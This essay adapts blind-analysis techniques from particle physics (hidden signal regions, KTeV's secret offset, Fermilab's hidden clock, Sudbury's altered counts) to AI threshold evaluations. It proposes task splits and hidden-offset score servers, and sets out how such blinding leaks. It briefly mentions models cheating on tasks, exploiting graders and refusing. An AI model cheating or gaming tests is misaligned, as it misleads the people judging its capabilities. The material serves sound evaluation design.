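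Two teams within the group ran separate analysis programs. The collaboration reviewed their expected results a week before the unblinding, and after a further review it let them unblind the simpler of their analyses. They postponed the more sensitive one to wait for an updated simulation. The two teams looked at the hidden region at about three in the morning on 15 June 2012, once they agreed on the expected results and the event counts. They found an excess in the same place as before. Combined with the 2011 data, it came to about four sigma, and the group presented it to the whole collaboration that afternoon.

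The other CMS searches worked the same way. *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (CMS Collaboration, 2012) reports that CMS formally approved and fixed its selection procedures before anyone examined the signal region. Its earlier searches had followed similar but less formal rules. According to *Observation of a New Particle* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2012), ATLAS tuned two of its searches on simulation and froze them before looking at any of the new data. In a third, it hid the events that would fit a Higgs mass between 110 and 140 GeV until its background predictions agreed with the data in control samples.

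Hiding the region in 2012 kept the 2011 bump from influencing which new events the teams selected. If biased cuts or chance had produced that bump, there would have been no particular reason to expect another at the same mass in the new data. Hiding the region could not remove any bias from the 2011 results, which the teams had already seen and included in their combined figures.

Chekanov (2021), in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, regards the Higgs search as a special case because physicists already knew what the particle should look like and roughly where to find it. Chekanov thinks they would have found it without blinding once they had enough data. Many other searches lack a good enough prediction of the background. In searches for new particles that decay into two jets (sprays of particles), theorists understand the background to within a few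 per cent, but the data are precise to a few tenths of a per cent. Physicists who open the box may therefore find a discrepancy that comes only from the faulty prediction. They then have to investigate it with the data in full view, so Chekanov prefers that they look at the data from the start and check any anomaly thoroughly.

### Prescaling

Physicists who hide the signal region can also miss something obvious. Klein and Roodman quote Burt Richter, who was looking for a rare pion decay and concentrated on reducing the background because an earlier experiment had put the limit at about one decay in a million. Then he heard that an experiment at CERN had seen the decay at about one in ten thousand. The signal was also in his data and "could have been seen on the first day".

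With prescaling, physicists would not miss a signal of that size, because their sample includes events from every region. They develop the entire analysis on the sample, freeze it, and then apply it to the rest of the data. A cut that enlarges a chance bump in the sample will have almost no such effect on the remaining data. The sample size varies widely, as these examples from Klein and Roodman's review show.

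| Experiment | Share used for development | What the team did with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| MiniBooNE (neutrinos) | 0.5% | Also used a hidden signal box |
| LIGO (gravitational waves) | 10% | Discarded the development share from the final results |
| NOMAD (neutrinos) | 20% | Analysed a first run openly, then a much larger run with a hidden box |
| Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (solar neutrinos) | 70% | Kept 30% in reserve to test for gross statistical bias |

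Prescaling depends on three assumptions. The sample must be chosen without bias, which is easy to do by choosing at random. It must also resemble the rest of the data. Conditions may change during a run, for example if part of a detector is switched off for a week or the beam becomes more intense, so physicists sometimes sample whole blocks of time, more often than the conditions change. Finally, the sample must be large enough to reveal the backgrounds but small enough not to bias the overall result.

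Klein and Roodman admit that, strictly speaking, this last assumption is almost always false. If physicists find no background events in a 10 per cent sample, the true average for a sample of that size could still be as high as three, at 95 per cent confidence. The other 90 per cent of the data could then contain about 27 background events. With a 0.5 per cent sample, the rest could contain nearly 600. Physicists therefore have to decide whether they can accept the background that might remain.

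A larger development sample reveals more but adds more bias if it stays in the final result. Suppose tuning has raised the result in the development sample by four percentage points. The combined result is then too high by 0.4 points if the sample is a tenth of the data, and by three points if it is three quarters. Klein and Roodman advise leaving the development sample out of the final result if it exceeds about 30 per cent of the data.

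### The three-way split of tasks

AI evaluators can develop their prompts and settings on some tasks and report the score on others. The main official guidance on how to do this is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026. The network brings together nine countries and the European Union, and was formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It advises evaluators to divide their tasks into three sets that have no tasks in common:

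- an exploratory set of about two to five tasks, for trying things out by hand and reading the model's answers
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks, for comparing prompts, settings and other elicitation choices
- an evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 per cent, for the final run only

Evaluators should not look at the evaluation set while tuning, and should record the settings they tried and rejected. The network calls tuning on the tasks that produce the reported score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. The percentages are a rule of thumb, according to a footnote, because the number of tasks in a set matters more than the set's share of the total.

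The network drew on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened for public comment in January 2026. It refers evaluators to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for details of the split. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises the checklist its researchers follow. They establish a baseline, run a pilot study, and guard against data leakage and differences between tuning and test tasks. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Because the gains can be that large, it makes sense to devote many tasks to tuning.

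The network also suggests using the exploratory set to check that results are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores, in case a provider is serving a degraded version of the model. Five tasks are too few to check this well, because a model that succeeds half the time will get between one and four of them right in 94 per cent of trials. With more tasks, evaluators would risk looking for faults only when a result disagrees with the published one, as Barlow describes in physics.

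This guidance covers tests that a program or another model can mark automatically. The network excludes trials with human participants and tests of agents, though it says many of its practices also apply to agents. Many threshold evaluations are human trials or agent tests.

For agents, METR (2024) had already proposed a split into a development set and a test set. Evaluators work on the development set until they have removed the simple faults and dealt with at least the five most important causes of failure. Then they run the test set. If a test run fails because of a refusal, a crash or a garbled instruction, METR lets them fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. If the model reasoned badly about a difficult concept, they count the run as a failure.

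This is looser than a blind analysis, because the evaluators decide which failures were spurious after seeing the test results. METR reduces the risk by defining the categories in detail and suggesting that a third party review the transcripts. It also counts a significant drop in the score after evaluators exclude or repeat runs as evidence of gaming. That safeguard catches evaluators who want a low score, but not those who want a high one and are too quick to call failures spurious. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

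### What a held-out set costs

By keeping tasks back, evaluators avoid one source of error but add to another, because they report a score based on fewer tasks. If a model succeeds on a proportion p of n independent tasks, the 95 per cent interval around its score is about

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At a success rate of 50 per cent, 200 tasks give a confidence interval of about ±7 percentage points. If the evaluators hold back a quarter of the tasks and report only that quarter, they have 50 tasks and an interval of about ±14 points. If the threshold is 60 per cent, a score of 50 per cent on all 200 tasks would show with reasonable confidence that the model is below it. The same score on 50 tasks would not, because the interval runs from 36 to 64 per cent. To hold out a quarter of the tasks and still have an interval of ±7 points, the evaluators would need 800 tasks.

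Running each task several times helps only partly. In a 2026 report on statistical models for evaluations, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider pool of questions that the benchmark represents. Repeated attempts make the estimate of benchmark accuracy more precise, but may do little for the estimate of accuracy on the wider pool. If the model had a 50% chance of solving every task, four attempts at each of 50 tasks would be as informative as one attempt at each of 200. If it always solved half the tasks and never solved the others, further attempts would add no information. Most real task sets fall between these extremes.

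Evaluators could also copy the physicists and hold back most of the data. With 50 of the 200 tasks for tuning and 150 for the final run, the interval would be ±8 points, only slightly wider than with all 200. But evaluators who tune on 50 tasks will see fewer kinds of failure and may elicit less of the model's ability, in which case they would measure a less capable set-up more precisely. Whether imprecision or under-elicitation matters more depends on how close the model is to the threshold and how much the last rounds of elicitation usually add. The network's footnote allows either choice.

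### What could serve as a sideband

A held-out set is more like prescaling than a hidden signal box, because the tuning tasks come from the same pool as the final ones. Evaluators might also try the equivalent of a sideband by developing their methods on tasks that don't test the dangerous ability. This is mostly a proposal, although evaluators already do parts of it.

Physicists use a sideband to estimate the background in the signal region. In a threshold evaluation, the nearest thing to background is success that does not come from the ability being tested, such as a lucky guess, a memorised answer or an exploit that the grader missed. Evaluators also need to find failures that conceal the ability, such as refusals and broken tools. Chekanov's strictest form of blinding requires a control region with as many events as the signal region, the same background processes and the same reconstruction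 methods. The possible sidebands for an AI evaluation only partly meet these requirements.

Easier tasks in the same field are the most obvious candidate. METR expects success rates to fall from near 100 per cent on the easiest tasks to near zero on the hardest. If a model often fails at the easy ones, something is probably wrong with the elicitation, and evaluators can find and fix the problem without seeing any hard tasks. But easy tasks are usually short, so they won't reveal that the model loses track of its plan after several hours or runs out of room for its notes.

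Harmless tasks of the same form could fill part of that gap. A protocol for growing a safe microbe can be as long and technical as one for a dangerous virus, so evaluators can use it to test the prompts, the tools and the marking scheme. They would learn little about refusals, because a model has less reason to refuse a harmless task. A model's ability on harmless tasks also may not carry over to dangerous ones. A forecast based on Claude Opus 4.6's gains on harmless biology tests would have been too high for the dangerous ones.

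Evaluators can also run the real tasks on earlier models. METR recommends testing the whole procedure on a well-understood reference model and checking that the score is reasonable. This is a good way to find broken tasks and faulty graders. It works less well for predicting cheating, since an estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate based on older models would have been too low.

These substitutes can therefore help evaluators get their equipment working before they see any scores that matter. Unlike E791's sideband, which predicted the background in the signal box, they can't predict what the score on the dangerous tasks should be.

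### When the split fails

Some task sets are too small to divide. Holding out a quarter of the 45 software problems in Anthropic's autonomy test would give only 11, and the interval around a score of 50 per cent would be about ±30 points. That would rarely be precise enough to settle a threshold decision. Evaluators with so few tasks may do better to tune on other material, such as easier or harmless tasks, and use the whole set for the final run.

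Tasks that come from the same template, software or scientific paper can cause a less visible problem. If evaluators divide them at random, similar tasks end up in both the tuning set and the final set, and a prompt that suits the tuning tasks will suit the final ones merely because they are alike. Physicists face the same difficulty with events that are correlated in time, so they sample in blocks. Evaluators can likewise put each group of related tasks entirely into one set.

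Doing so prevents the leak but doesn't make the tasks independent. In an extreme case, 50 held-out tasks might form ten families of five, and the model might solve either all or none of the tasks in each family. The evaluators would have only ten independent results, and their interval would be ±31 points instead of ±14. With so few families, the two sets may also differ a lot in difficulty. METR treats a much higher score on the development set as a possible sign of overfitting, but it could also mean that the harder families ended up in the test set. To tell these explanations apart, evaluators could follow METR's suggestion to also test an agent they have fitted less closely to the development tasks.

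### Using the same held-out tasks again

An evaluation set works as intended only once, because evaluators who see a disappointing final score, return to tuning and run the set again have started to tune on it. If they test 20 equally good set-ups on the same 50 tasks, and each has a true success rate of 50 per cent, the best score will average about 63 per cent.

Machine learning researchers rarely use a held-out data set only once, and its accuracy estimates stop being valid when their models come to depend on it, as one of the inventors of a remedy wrote for IBM Research (2015). *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, Science, 2015) describes that remedy.

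The analysts never see the held-out data. They submit each idea to a program that compares how well the idea performs on the training data and on the held-out data. If the two results are close, the program returns only the training figure, so the analysts learn almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, the program returns the held-out figure with some random noise added. It can give only a fixed number of these noisy answers.

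The method needs a lot of data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives a formula for how much the program's answers can depend on any single item:

ε = 2B/(σn),

where B is the budget, σ is the typical size of the noise and n is the number of held-out items. If ε is 1, changing one item can multiply the probability of any given answer by at most about 2.7. With a budget of five and 10,000 items, evaluators could keep ε at 1 by adding noise of about a tenth of a percentage point. With 50 tasks they would need noise of about 20 points, which is more than the uncertainty they already have. For most threshold evaluations, it would be more practical to write new tasks or to limit the number of final runs.

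Physicists can get new data more easily than evaluators can. The collider produced new collisions for the Higgs teams in 2012, while evaluators have to write new tasks, often with the help of expensive specialists. Reusing the old evaluation set for the next model is risky because evaluators who have read the failures from the last final run know what the hidden tasks require, and may design the next set of tools to match.

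Tasks can also leak into the training data of later models. NIST (2026) has begun a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, and evaluators can encrypt tasks for the same purpose. Neither measure helps if the evaluators remember the tasks.

### What the tuning score gives away

Evaluators can know roughly how a test will turn out even if the evaluation set is fresh. If they tune on 150 tasks and hold back 50, they spend weeks looking at a score with an interval of ±8 points before they run the held-out test, which has an interval of ±14. Overfitting aside, the tuning score is the better estimate of which side of the threshold the model is on. A MiniBooNE physicist who had seen 0.5 per cent of the data knew much less about how the result would turn out.

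Klein and Roodman warn that prescaling alone prevents only statistical bias, which comes from fitting choices to chance features of the sample. Other choices affect the tuning and held-out sets alike. If evaluators stop elicitation early because the tuning score looks safe, the final run will measure the same half-finished set-up. If they choose a rule on cheating because it lowers the tuning score, it will lower the held-out score too. Because the two scores will agree, a reader may think the result is sound.

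With a smaller tuning set, evaluators could still find broken tools and refusals but would learn less about the verdict. With 20 tasks, the interval is ±22 points, which would also make it hard to tell a good prompt from a slightly better one. If evaluators need a large tuning set, they could hide the absolute scores and see only the differences between set-ups, as physicists do when they add a hidden offset to a result.

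## Hiding the number: offsets and altered counts

Physicists making a precise measurement can hide the final number while still seeing the relevant events, which they usually need to test the analysis. The analysis program adds a constant that nobody on the team knows, so every result is wrong by the same amount. The team can see how far each change to the analysis moves the result without knowing its actual value. Alvarez had suggested something similar for the free-quark experiment at Stanford. Klein and Roodman credit the first use of this hidden offset to KTeV, a kaon experiment at Fermilab.

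### KTeV's hidden constant

CP symmetry means that physics works the same way if every particle is swapped for its antiparticle and left is swapped for right. Since 1964 physicists had known that neutral kaons break this symmetry slightly. KTeV set out to measure whether the decay process itself breaks it, an effect called direct CP violation. Neutral kaons come in a long-lived form, K_L, and a short-lived form, K_S. Both can decay into two neutral pions or two charged ones. The team compared four decay rates:

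(K_L → π⁰π⁰ / K_S → π⁰π⁰) ÷ (K_L → π⁺π⁻ / K_S → π⁺π⁻) = 1 − 6 Re(ε′/ε).

If there is no direct CP violation, ε′/ε is zero and the double ratio is exactly one. KTeV wanted to measure ε′/ε to within 1 or 2 × 10⁻⁴, which required knowing the double ratio to about 0.1 per cent. But the detector caught K_L and K_S decays with different efficiencies, and the team had to use a simulation to correct for this, by roughly 10 per cent. If that correction were wrong by a hundredth of its size, the error would be as large as the precision the team wanted.

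The team might also have wanted to match one of several earlier numbers. The collaboration's 1999 paper, *Observation of Direct CP Violation in K_{S,L} to ππ Decays* (Alavi-Harati et al.), lists them. An earlier Fermilab experiment, E731, had found (7.4 ± 5.9) × 10⁻⁴, and NA31 at CERN had found (23 ± 6.5) × 10⁻⁴. Klein and Roodman put the disagreement between the two results at about 2.5 standard deviations, though the published uncertainties give only 1.8. Most recent theoretical estimates were near or below 10 × 10⁻⁴, and a rival theory predicted zero.

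KTeV therefore changed its fitting program to display

ε′/ε (hidden) = (+1 or −1) × ε′/ε + C.

A random number generator chose both the sign and C. It drew C from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and about 60 × 10⁻⁴ wide, nearly four times the gap between the two earlier results. Suppose the true value was 28 and C was −45, both in units of 10⁻⁴. The program would have displayed −17 if the chosen sign was plus and −73 if it was minus, and the team could not have learned anything useful about the true value from either number.

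KTeV also hid the sign because C hides only the value. With C alone, physicists who favoured NA31's higher figure could still have seen which corrections raised the result and accepted those more readily than corrections that lowered it. With the sign unknown, an increase in the displayed value might mean that the actual result had fallen. KTeV could not fully evaluate its systematic errors without knowing the sign, so it had to reveal the sign before C. The physicists therefore knew which way each change moved the result during the last part of the analysis.

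The offset barely hindered the analysis. According to *CP Violation in K0 Decays*, the KTeV team checked its model of the detector on much more common decays, such as those into three neutral pions. It then used the two-pion decays to measure the lifetime of the short-lived kaon and the mass difference between the two kaons, and found that the charged and neutral samples agreed. The double ratio was the only comparison it could not make. The team analysed charged and neutral decays almost separately anyway, so waiting to see the ratio did little harm.

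The physicists removed C one week before they announced the result, which was (28.0 ± 4.1) × 10⁻⁴. That is nearly seven standard deviations from zero, and higher than most theorists had expected. It also agreed better with NA31 than with E731, whose technique KTeV had inherited. In an open analysis, the team might well have seen a number that high and gone looking for a mistake.

KTeV reported a lower value, 20.7 ± 2.8, in 2003, and *The Final Measurement of Epsilon'/Epsilon from KTeV* (2009) gives 19.2 ± 2.1, based on the full data set and an improved analysis of the neutral decays. The final value is below the 1999 value by about twice the uncertainty stated in 1999. The offset kept the team's expectations from influencing the first result, but it could not correct for chance or flaws in the analysis.

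### When a plot gives the answer away

BABAR was measuring sin2β, which describes how differently B mesons and their antiparticles decay over time, and other measurements suggested a value of about 0.7. The team hid the fitted number as KTeV had, but it also had to look at the distribution of decay times to check that its fit described the data. When it plotted particles and antiparticles separately, one distribution leaned towards positive times and the other towards negative times, so anyone looking could estimate the size and sign of the asymmetry by eye.

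For its first measurements BABAR disguised the time axis. In place of the true decay time Δt, the plots showed

Δt (hidden) = (+1 or −1) × s × Δt + offset,

where s is +1 for particles and −1 for antiparticles. The factor s flips one distribution so that the two lean the same way and lie almost on top of each other. Each distribution is also lopsided around zero, which would have given the asymmetry away on its own, so the unknown offset hides where zero is. The fit itself still used the true times.

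The team also could not draw the fitted curve over the data, because a smooth curve would have shown the asymmetry that the scatter of the data points obscured. It plotted only the differences between the two. Roodman calls this a small complication.

By its third public result, BABAR had found a simpler remedy: plotting particles and antiparticles together, so that the two asymmetries cancel. Experience had shown that the team didn't need to check the separate plots, which it had previously taken some trouble to disguise.

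### Two teams and a secret clock

The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, behaves like a tiny magnet. Its magnetism is about a tenth of a per cent stronger than the simplest theory predicts, and physicists measure this excess, called the anomaly, because undiscovered particles could affect it. They store muons in a magnetic ring, where the direction of a muon's spin turns relative to its direction of travel. The frequency of this turning, ω_a, depends on the anomaly and the strength of the magnetic field. To calculate the anomaly, physicists need both ω_a and a  second frequency, ω_p, which measures the field.

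The muon g−2 experiment at Brookhaven gave these frequencies to two separate teams. Each team added its own hidden offset to its measurement, so they could discuss their progress without anyone being able to work out the ratio. They combined the frequencies only when both analyses were complete. Neither team could guess the other's number. The review article *Muon g-2* explains that physicists knew the expected frequencies only to many parts per million, while the final result was precise to about half a part per million.

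Klein and Roodman don't count parallel analyses as blind if each team can calculate the answer alone. Such teams may catch each other's mistakes, but they may also expect the same answer. Brookhaven's arrangement counts as blind because neither team could get an answer without the other.

Brookhaven's measurement disagreed with the theoretical prediction, and the gap grew to about 3.5 standard deviations as calculations improved. The successor experiment at Fermilab therefore began with two well-known values, and a result close to either would have seemed right to some physicists.

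The Fermilab team hid a property of the equipment, as Dunnington had hidden an angle. Physicists at the University of California at Irvine had done the same in 1985 in a test of Newton's law of gravity. They were aiming for a precision of one part in 10,000, but they knew the mass of one 43-gram test weight only to within one per cent. Someone outside the group kept the exact figure. The physicists wanted to avoid a "slackening of analysis effort" once the answer began to look right.

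*Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Fermilab experiment shifted the master clock for its detectors from 40 megahertz to a secret frequency between 39.997 and 39.999 megahertz. Analysts who assumed 40 megahertz therefore got a turning frequency that was wrong by between 25 and 75 parts per million. That range is about 400 times as wide as the final uncertainty.

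According to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022), only two people, both outside the collaboration, knew the true frequency. *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020) reports that the clock sat in a covered, locked crate, which independent Fermilab scientists checked every week. These precautions make the clock harder to bypass than KTeV's constant, because an analyst can delete an offset from a program but needs the true frequency to correct data recorded with the wrong clock.

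Several teams analysed the same data, and each added its own offset in software so that no team's result could drift towards the others'. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) describes the procedure for the first year's data. Each team chose a phrase, and a standard program turned it into a random offset without displaying the offset. The same phrase always produced the same offset, so a team could compare new results with earlier ones.

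When the teams had finished, they switched to a common offset, still unknown to them, so that they could compare their results without learning the true value. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for the final result, this comparison exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses behind the average. Fixing them moved those two results by a few parts per billion, compared with a statistical uncertainty of 114 parts per billion. The collaboration learned the clock's true frequency only after it had completed and frozen everything else.

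Fermilab measured the anomaly as 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion, in line with the Brookhaven value. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (2026) reports that new theoretical calculations seem to have settled the 25-year-old puzzle, although they clash with other experimental results. If the Fermilab analysts had been able to steer their result towards the older prediction, their target would have been a number that theorists later revised.

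### Altering the count

A fixed offset is harder to use when the result is a count, because analysts can count the events themselves. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, a detector in Canada that held 1,000 tonnes of heavy water, measured how many neutrinos of all types arrive from the Sun. Some of them break up a deuterium nucleus in the water and release a neutron, so the team was in effect counting neutrons. The team had already published one measurement when it dissolved two tonnes of salt in the water and made another. It wanted the second measurement to be independent of the first.

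The team added real neutrons that cosmic-ray muons had knocked loose in the tank. These look almost identical to the neutrons that neutrinos release, except that a muon comes first. The analysis normally discards everything in the 20 seconds after a muon. For the blind analysis, the team opened a short gap in this veto, near the 5 milliseconds that a neutron typically takes to be captured. This let in about as many extra neutrons as the team expected from neutrinos. The analysts didn't know where the gap was or how long it lasted.

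Adding events still leaves a clue, since the true count cannot be higher than the visible one. If the visible count looked low even with the extra neutrons, analysts would have reason to search harder for neutrons they had missed than for background they had let in. So the team also removed an unknown share of all events, and the true count could then be higher or lower than the visible one. Klein and Roodman put the share at 20 to 40 per cent. The team's own paper, *Measurement of the Total Active 8B Solar Neutrino Flux* by Ahmed, Anthony and colleagues, says only that it was less than 30 per cent.

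A third way to hide the number was to multiply the probability that a neutrino releases a neutron by an unknown factor. According to *The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory* (2016), this factor went into the simulation code, so even an analyst who knew the right count would have converted it into the wrong number of neutrinos.

After unblinding, the team measured 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second. Its first measurement, made under the same assumptions, had given 5.09 million, and the two agree well within their uncertainties. Without those assumptions, the new measurement gave 5.21 million.

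*Measurement of the Solar Neutrino Flux with an Array of Neutron Detectors* (2008) describes how the observatory altered its counts again in its third phase, this time also giving analysts one month of unaltered data for tuning their cuts. The analysts used three methods in parallel. In *Independent Measurement of the Total Active 8B Solar Neutrino Flux*, Aharmim, Ahmed and colleagues (2008) report that a comparison after unblinding revealed wrong inputs in two of the methods and a poor algorithm in one. Neither problem affected the main result much. Fermilab's common offset, by contrast, let its teams find such disagreements before unblinding.

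### A score server for AI evaluations

Evaluators could hide a model's score in the same way. A custodian would run a program, called a score server, that marks the model's attempts and returns the true score plus a hidden constant C. It is unclear whether any published evaluation has done this. Anthropic's account of its tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's account of its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol mention no hidden offset.

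Suppose the threshold is 50 and the custodian has drawn a C of −17. The evaluators run a baseline and then make two changes.

| Set-up | True score | Score the evaluators see |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42 | 25 |
| Better tools | 48 | 31 |
| Better tools and a rewritten prompt | 51 | 34 |

The people doing elicitation learn that the tools added six points and the prompt added three, which is what they need for that work, without learning that the prompt took the model across the threshold.

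The offset would help most with the decision to stop, because evaluators who don't know C can't stop just because the score looks safe. They would need another criterion, most obviously the recent rate of improvement. For instance, they could agree to stop when five changes in a row have added less than a point in total.

C has to stay the same throughout the tuning of one model. If the server drew a new C for each run, evaluators could not compare two set-ups, and they could find the true score by running one set-up many times and averaging. The offset also doesn't correct for luck. The best of 20 set-ups looks too good by the same amount with or without it, so evaluators would still need a final run on the evaluation set. Using both methods helps, because an offset on the tuning scores hides the verdict that a large tuning set would otherwise reveal.

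### How wide the offset must be

Evaluators always have some idea of the score, because they know how the previous model did and how this one performs elsewhere. If the offset C is small compared with their uncertainty, they can still learn a lot about the true score from the displayed one.

Suppose they expect a score of about 50, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the threshold is also 50. The custodian draws C from a normal distribution centred on zero. The evaluators' best guess is that the model has crossed the threshold whenever the display is above 50. The chance that they are right is

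P = ½ + (1/π) × arcsin(σ / √(σ² + σ_C²)),

where σ is the spread of their expectations and σ_C is the spread of the offset.

| Spread of C | Chance of guessing the right side |
|---|---|
| 8 points | 75% |
| 17 points | 64% |
| 30 points | 58% |
| 60 points | 54% |

A coin toss would be right half the time. KTeV's offset was about as wide, relative to the gap between the two earlier results, as the 30-point offset here. But a test score must fall between 0 and 100, while the number KTeV displayed had no such limits.

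### What the ends of the scale give away

Because no true score is below 0 or above 100, every display narrows the range of possible offsets. If the lowest display so far is d_min and the highest is d_max, then

d_max − 100 ≤ C ≤ d_min.

In the example with 25, 31 and 34, C could be anything from −66 to 25, so evaluators would learn almost nothing about C. But suppose C is −45 and an early set-up works so badly that its true score is 5. The server displays −40, so evaluators can conclude that C is −40 or lower. When a later run displays 10, they know its true score is at least 50, so the model has reached the threshold.

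Evaluators could also find C on purpose. If they submit an agent that does nothing, its true score is 0 and the server returns C exactly. An older model with a published score on the same tasks would work just as well. They could easily learn C by accident too, because a broken tool may make every task fail early in elicitation. KTeV did not face this risk, because nobody could give it kaons whose ε′/ε was known to be zero.

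The custodian could close these gaps by drawing a separate C for each model and by reporting a fault instead of a number whenever nearly every task fails. The evaluators would then know that the score was close to zero, but they would know that from the crash anyway.

A log-odds scale removes the hard ends. If p is the share of tasks that the model solves, its log-odds are

L = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is zero at 50 per cent and has no upper or lower limit. The server would add its constant to L instead of to the percentage. True scores of 42, 48 and 51 per cent become −0.32, −0.08 and 0.04, and with a constant of −0.9 the evaluators would see −1.22, −0.98 and −0.86. No display would be impossible for any value of the constant. An empty agent would still give the constant away, though, because evaluators have to assign some agreed finite value to a score of zero.

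The log-odds scale can also reveal the true scores if the server reports too many decimals, because the gap between neighbouring scores varies along the scale. Suppose there are 100 tasks and the true scores are 42, 48 and 51. The difference between the first two is 0.24273 on the log-odds scale, which matches only four pairs of whole-number scores: 13 and 16, 42 and 48, 52 and 58, and 84 and 87. The difference between the second and third is 0.12005, and of those four pairs, only 42 and 48 can be followed by a whole-number score at that distance. An evaluator could therefore use a short program to recover all three scores from their differences.

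Rounding to one decimal prevents this. The evaluators would see −1.2, −1.0 and −0.9, and many sets of scores could produce those values. Near the middle of the scale, a tenth equals about 2.5 percentage points, which is small compared with the ±10 points of sampling error in a test with 100 tasks.

A drawback of the log-odds scale is that evaluators would know less about how large a change is in percentage points. A gain of 0.24 could be six percentage points or three, depending on the model's starting score. Evaluators could still use the gains to rank set-ups, which is most of what elicitation requires.

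### What else would reveal the score

BABAR's experience suggests that hiding the headline number is not enough, because a plot can reveal it. The nearest equivalent in AI evaluation is a list of results by task, since anyone can count the passes. Evaluators who read transcripts can also often judge success for themselves. Even an error bar can reveal the score, because its size varies with the score. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 points at a score of 50 and 3 points at a score of 10, so the server should report the same standard error for all runs.

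Evaluators still need to know why attempts fail. The server could show them what share of failures each cause accounts for, such as 40 per cent for tool crashes and 25 per cent for refusals, without showing how many attempts failed. BABAR did much the same when it plotted the differences between the curve and the data but left out the curve.

The server also has to be the only place where anyone can work out the score. For example, the score in Anthropic's test of speeding up code for AI chips has no upper limit, so a server could multiply it by a hidden factor, as Sudbury did with its reaction probability. With a factor of 0.4, evaluators would see Claude Opus 4.6's 427-fold speedup as 171-fold. But they could find the real speedup by running and timing the code themselves, while Fermilab's analysts could not bypass their clock so easily.

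### Why evaluators can't hide the sign

Evaluators judge a change in elicitation mainly by whether the score goes up, so KTeV's hidden sign would make elicitation impossible. With a minus sign and a C of 80, true scores of 42, 48 and 51 would appear as 38, 32 and 29, and evaluators would discard the better tools and the better prompt. KTeV could work without knowing the sign because a higher ε′/ε was no better than a lower one, and it judged each change by whether the simulation matched the data.

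The direction of an effect matters much less when evaluators settle the scoring rule. They need to examine a task to decide whether it is broken, but they don't need to know whether dropping it would raise the score. The server could report only the size of the effect, so that they can judge whether the question is worth their time. If they also knew the direction, the offset would offer little protection, because someone hoping for a low score could accept every correction that lowered it without knowing C.

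Sometimes evaluators can work out which way a choice will move the result, even when an offset hides the number. Counting a cheating run as a success rather than a failure, for example, can never lower the score. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, no offset could have concealed which rule on cheating would give the shortest time horizon. Evaluators have to fix such rules before they see any effect.

### Removing or adding tasks

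Sudbury's method of removing events does not carry over directly to AI evaluation. Its analysts were measuring a count, which they could not correct without knowing how many events were missing. An AI score is usually a success rate, and removing tasks at random lowers the successes and the total together. Suppose a model solves 102 of 200 tasks, or 51 per cent, and the custodian removes 60 tasks at random. About 71 of the remaining 140 will be successes, which is again 51 per cent. The rate in the reduced set will usually be within five points of the full one, so removing tasks hides the outcome only when a few points could change it.

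The custodian could also hide how many tasks remain. If evaluators know only that the model solved 71 tasks and that between 20 and 40 per cent of the original 200 are missing, the success rate could be from 44 to 59 per cent. They could still compare set-ups, as long as the same tasks were left out each time. But the custodian would have to run the tests to keep the evaluators from learning the number of tasks.

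Adding tasks works better for a rate. If the custodian mixes 60 impossible tasks into a set of 100, scores of 42, 48 and 51 per cent become 26, 30 and 32. The displayed scores stay between 0 and 100, and an agent that does nothing scores 0 whatever the mixture, which avoids both leaks at the ends of the scale. As at Sudbury, additions of only one kind would leave a clue, because the true score could not be lower than the displayed one. The custodian would therefore also add an unknown number of very easy tasks. Evaluators would see which set-up was better but not by how many points. The method also fails if they can recognise the added tasks, and a close reader may easily spot an impossible one.

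### Two elicitation teams

A developer with two elicitation teams could follow Fermilab and give each team its own offset. Suppose one team's true score is 51 but it sees 34, while the other's true score is 44 but it sees 56. Neither team can tell from these numbers which is ahead, so neither has a reason to relax or to copy the other.

When both teams have finished, the custodian switches them to a common offset of, say, 5, and they see 56 and 49. The weaker team now knows that it missed something worth seven points. The teams can look for the cause and fix it without learning whether either true score is above 50. This would directly test the quality of the elicitation, which a single team has no good way to do. It would also double the most laborious part of the evaluation, and sampling error alone could produce a gap of seven points on 100 tasks.

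### Dividing the threshold from the measurement

Another proposal, based on Brookhaven's divided analysis, needs no score server. One group would decide what score counts as crossing the threshold, without seeing how the model performs. Another would elicit and measure the model's performance without knowing that score. The measuring group could read every transcript and see the true scores of 42, 48 and 51, because they couldn't tell which of them crossed the threshold.

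The evaluation most like the Brookhaven experiment would compare the model with a threshold based on human experts' performance. One group would give the tasks to specialists and the other would give them to the model, much as one Brookhaven team measured the magnetic field and the other measured the muons. If the groups needed to discuss faulty tasks, each could add its own hidden offset to its results.

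Such a division would have helped with two of Anthropic's tests on Claude Opus 4.6. If the people measuring its virology score had not known the threshold, readers would have less reason to wonder why the score fell just below it. If a separate group without access to the new results had changed the threshold for the virus protocols, it would hardly matter that Anthropic gave no date for the change.

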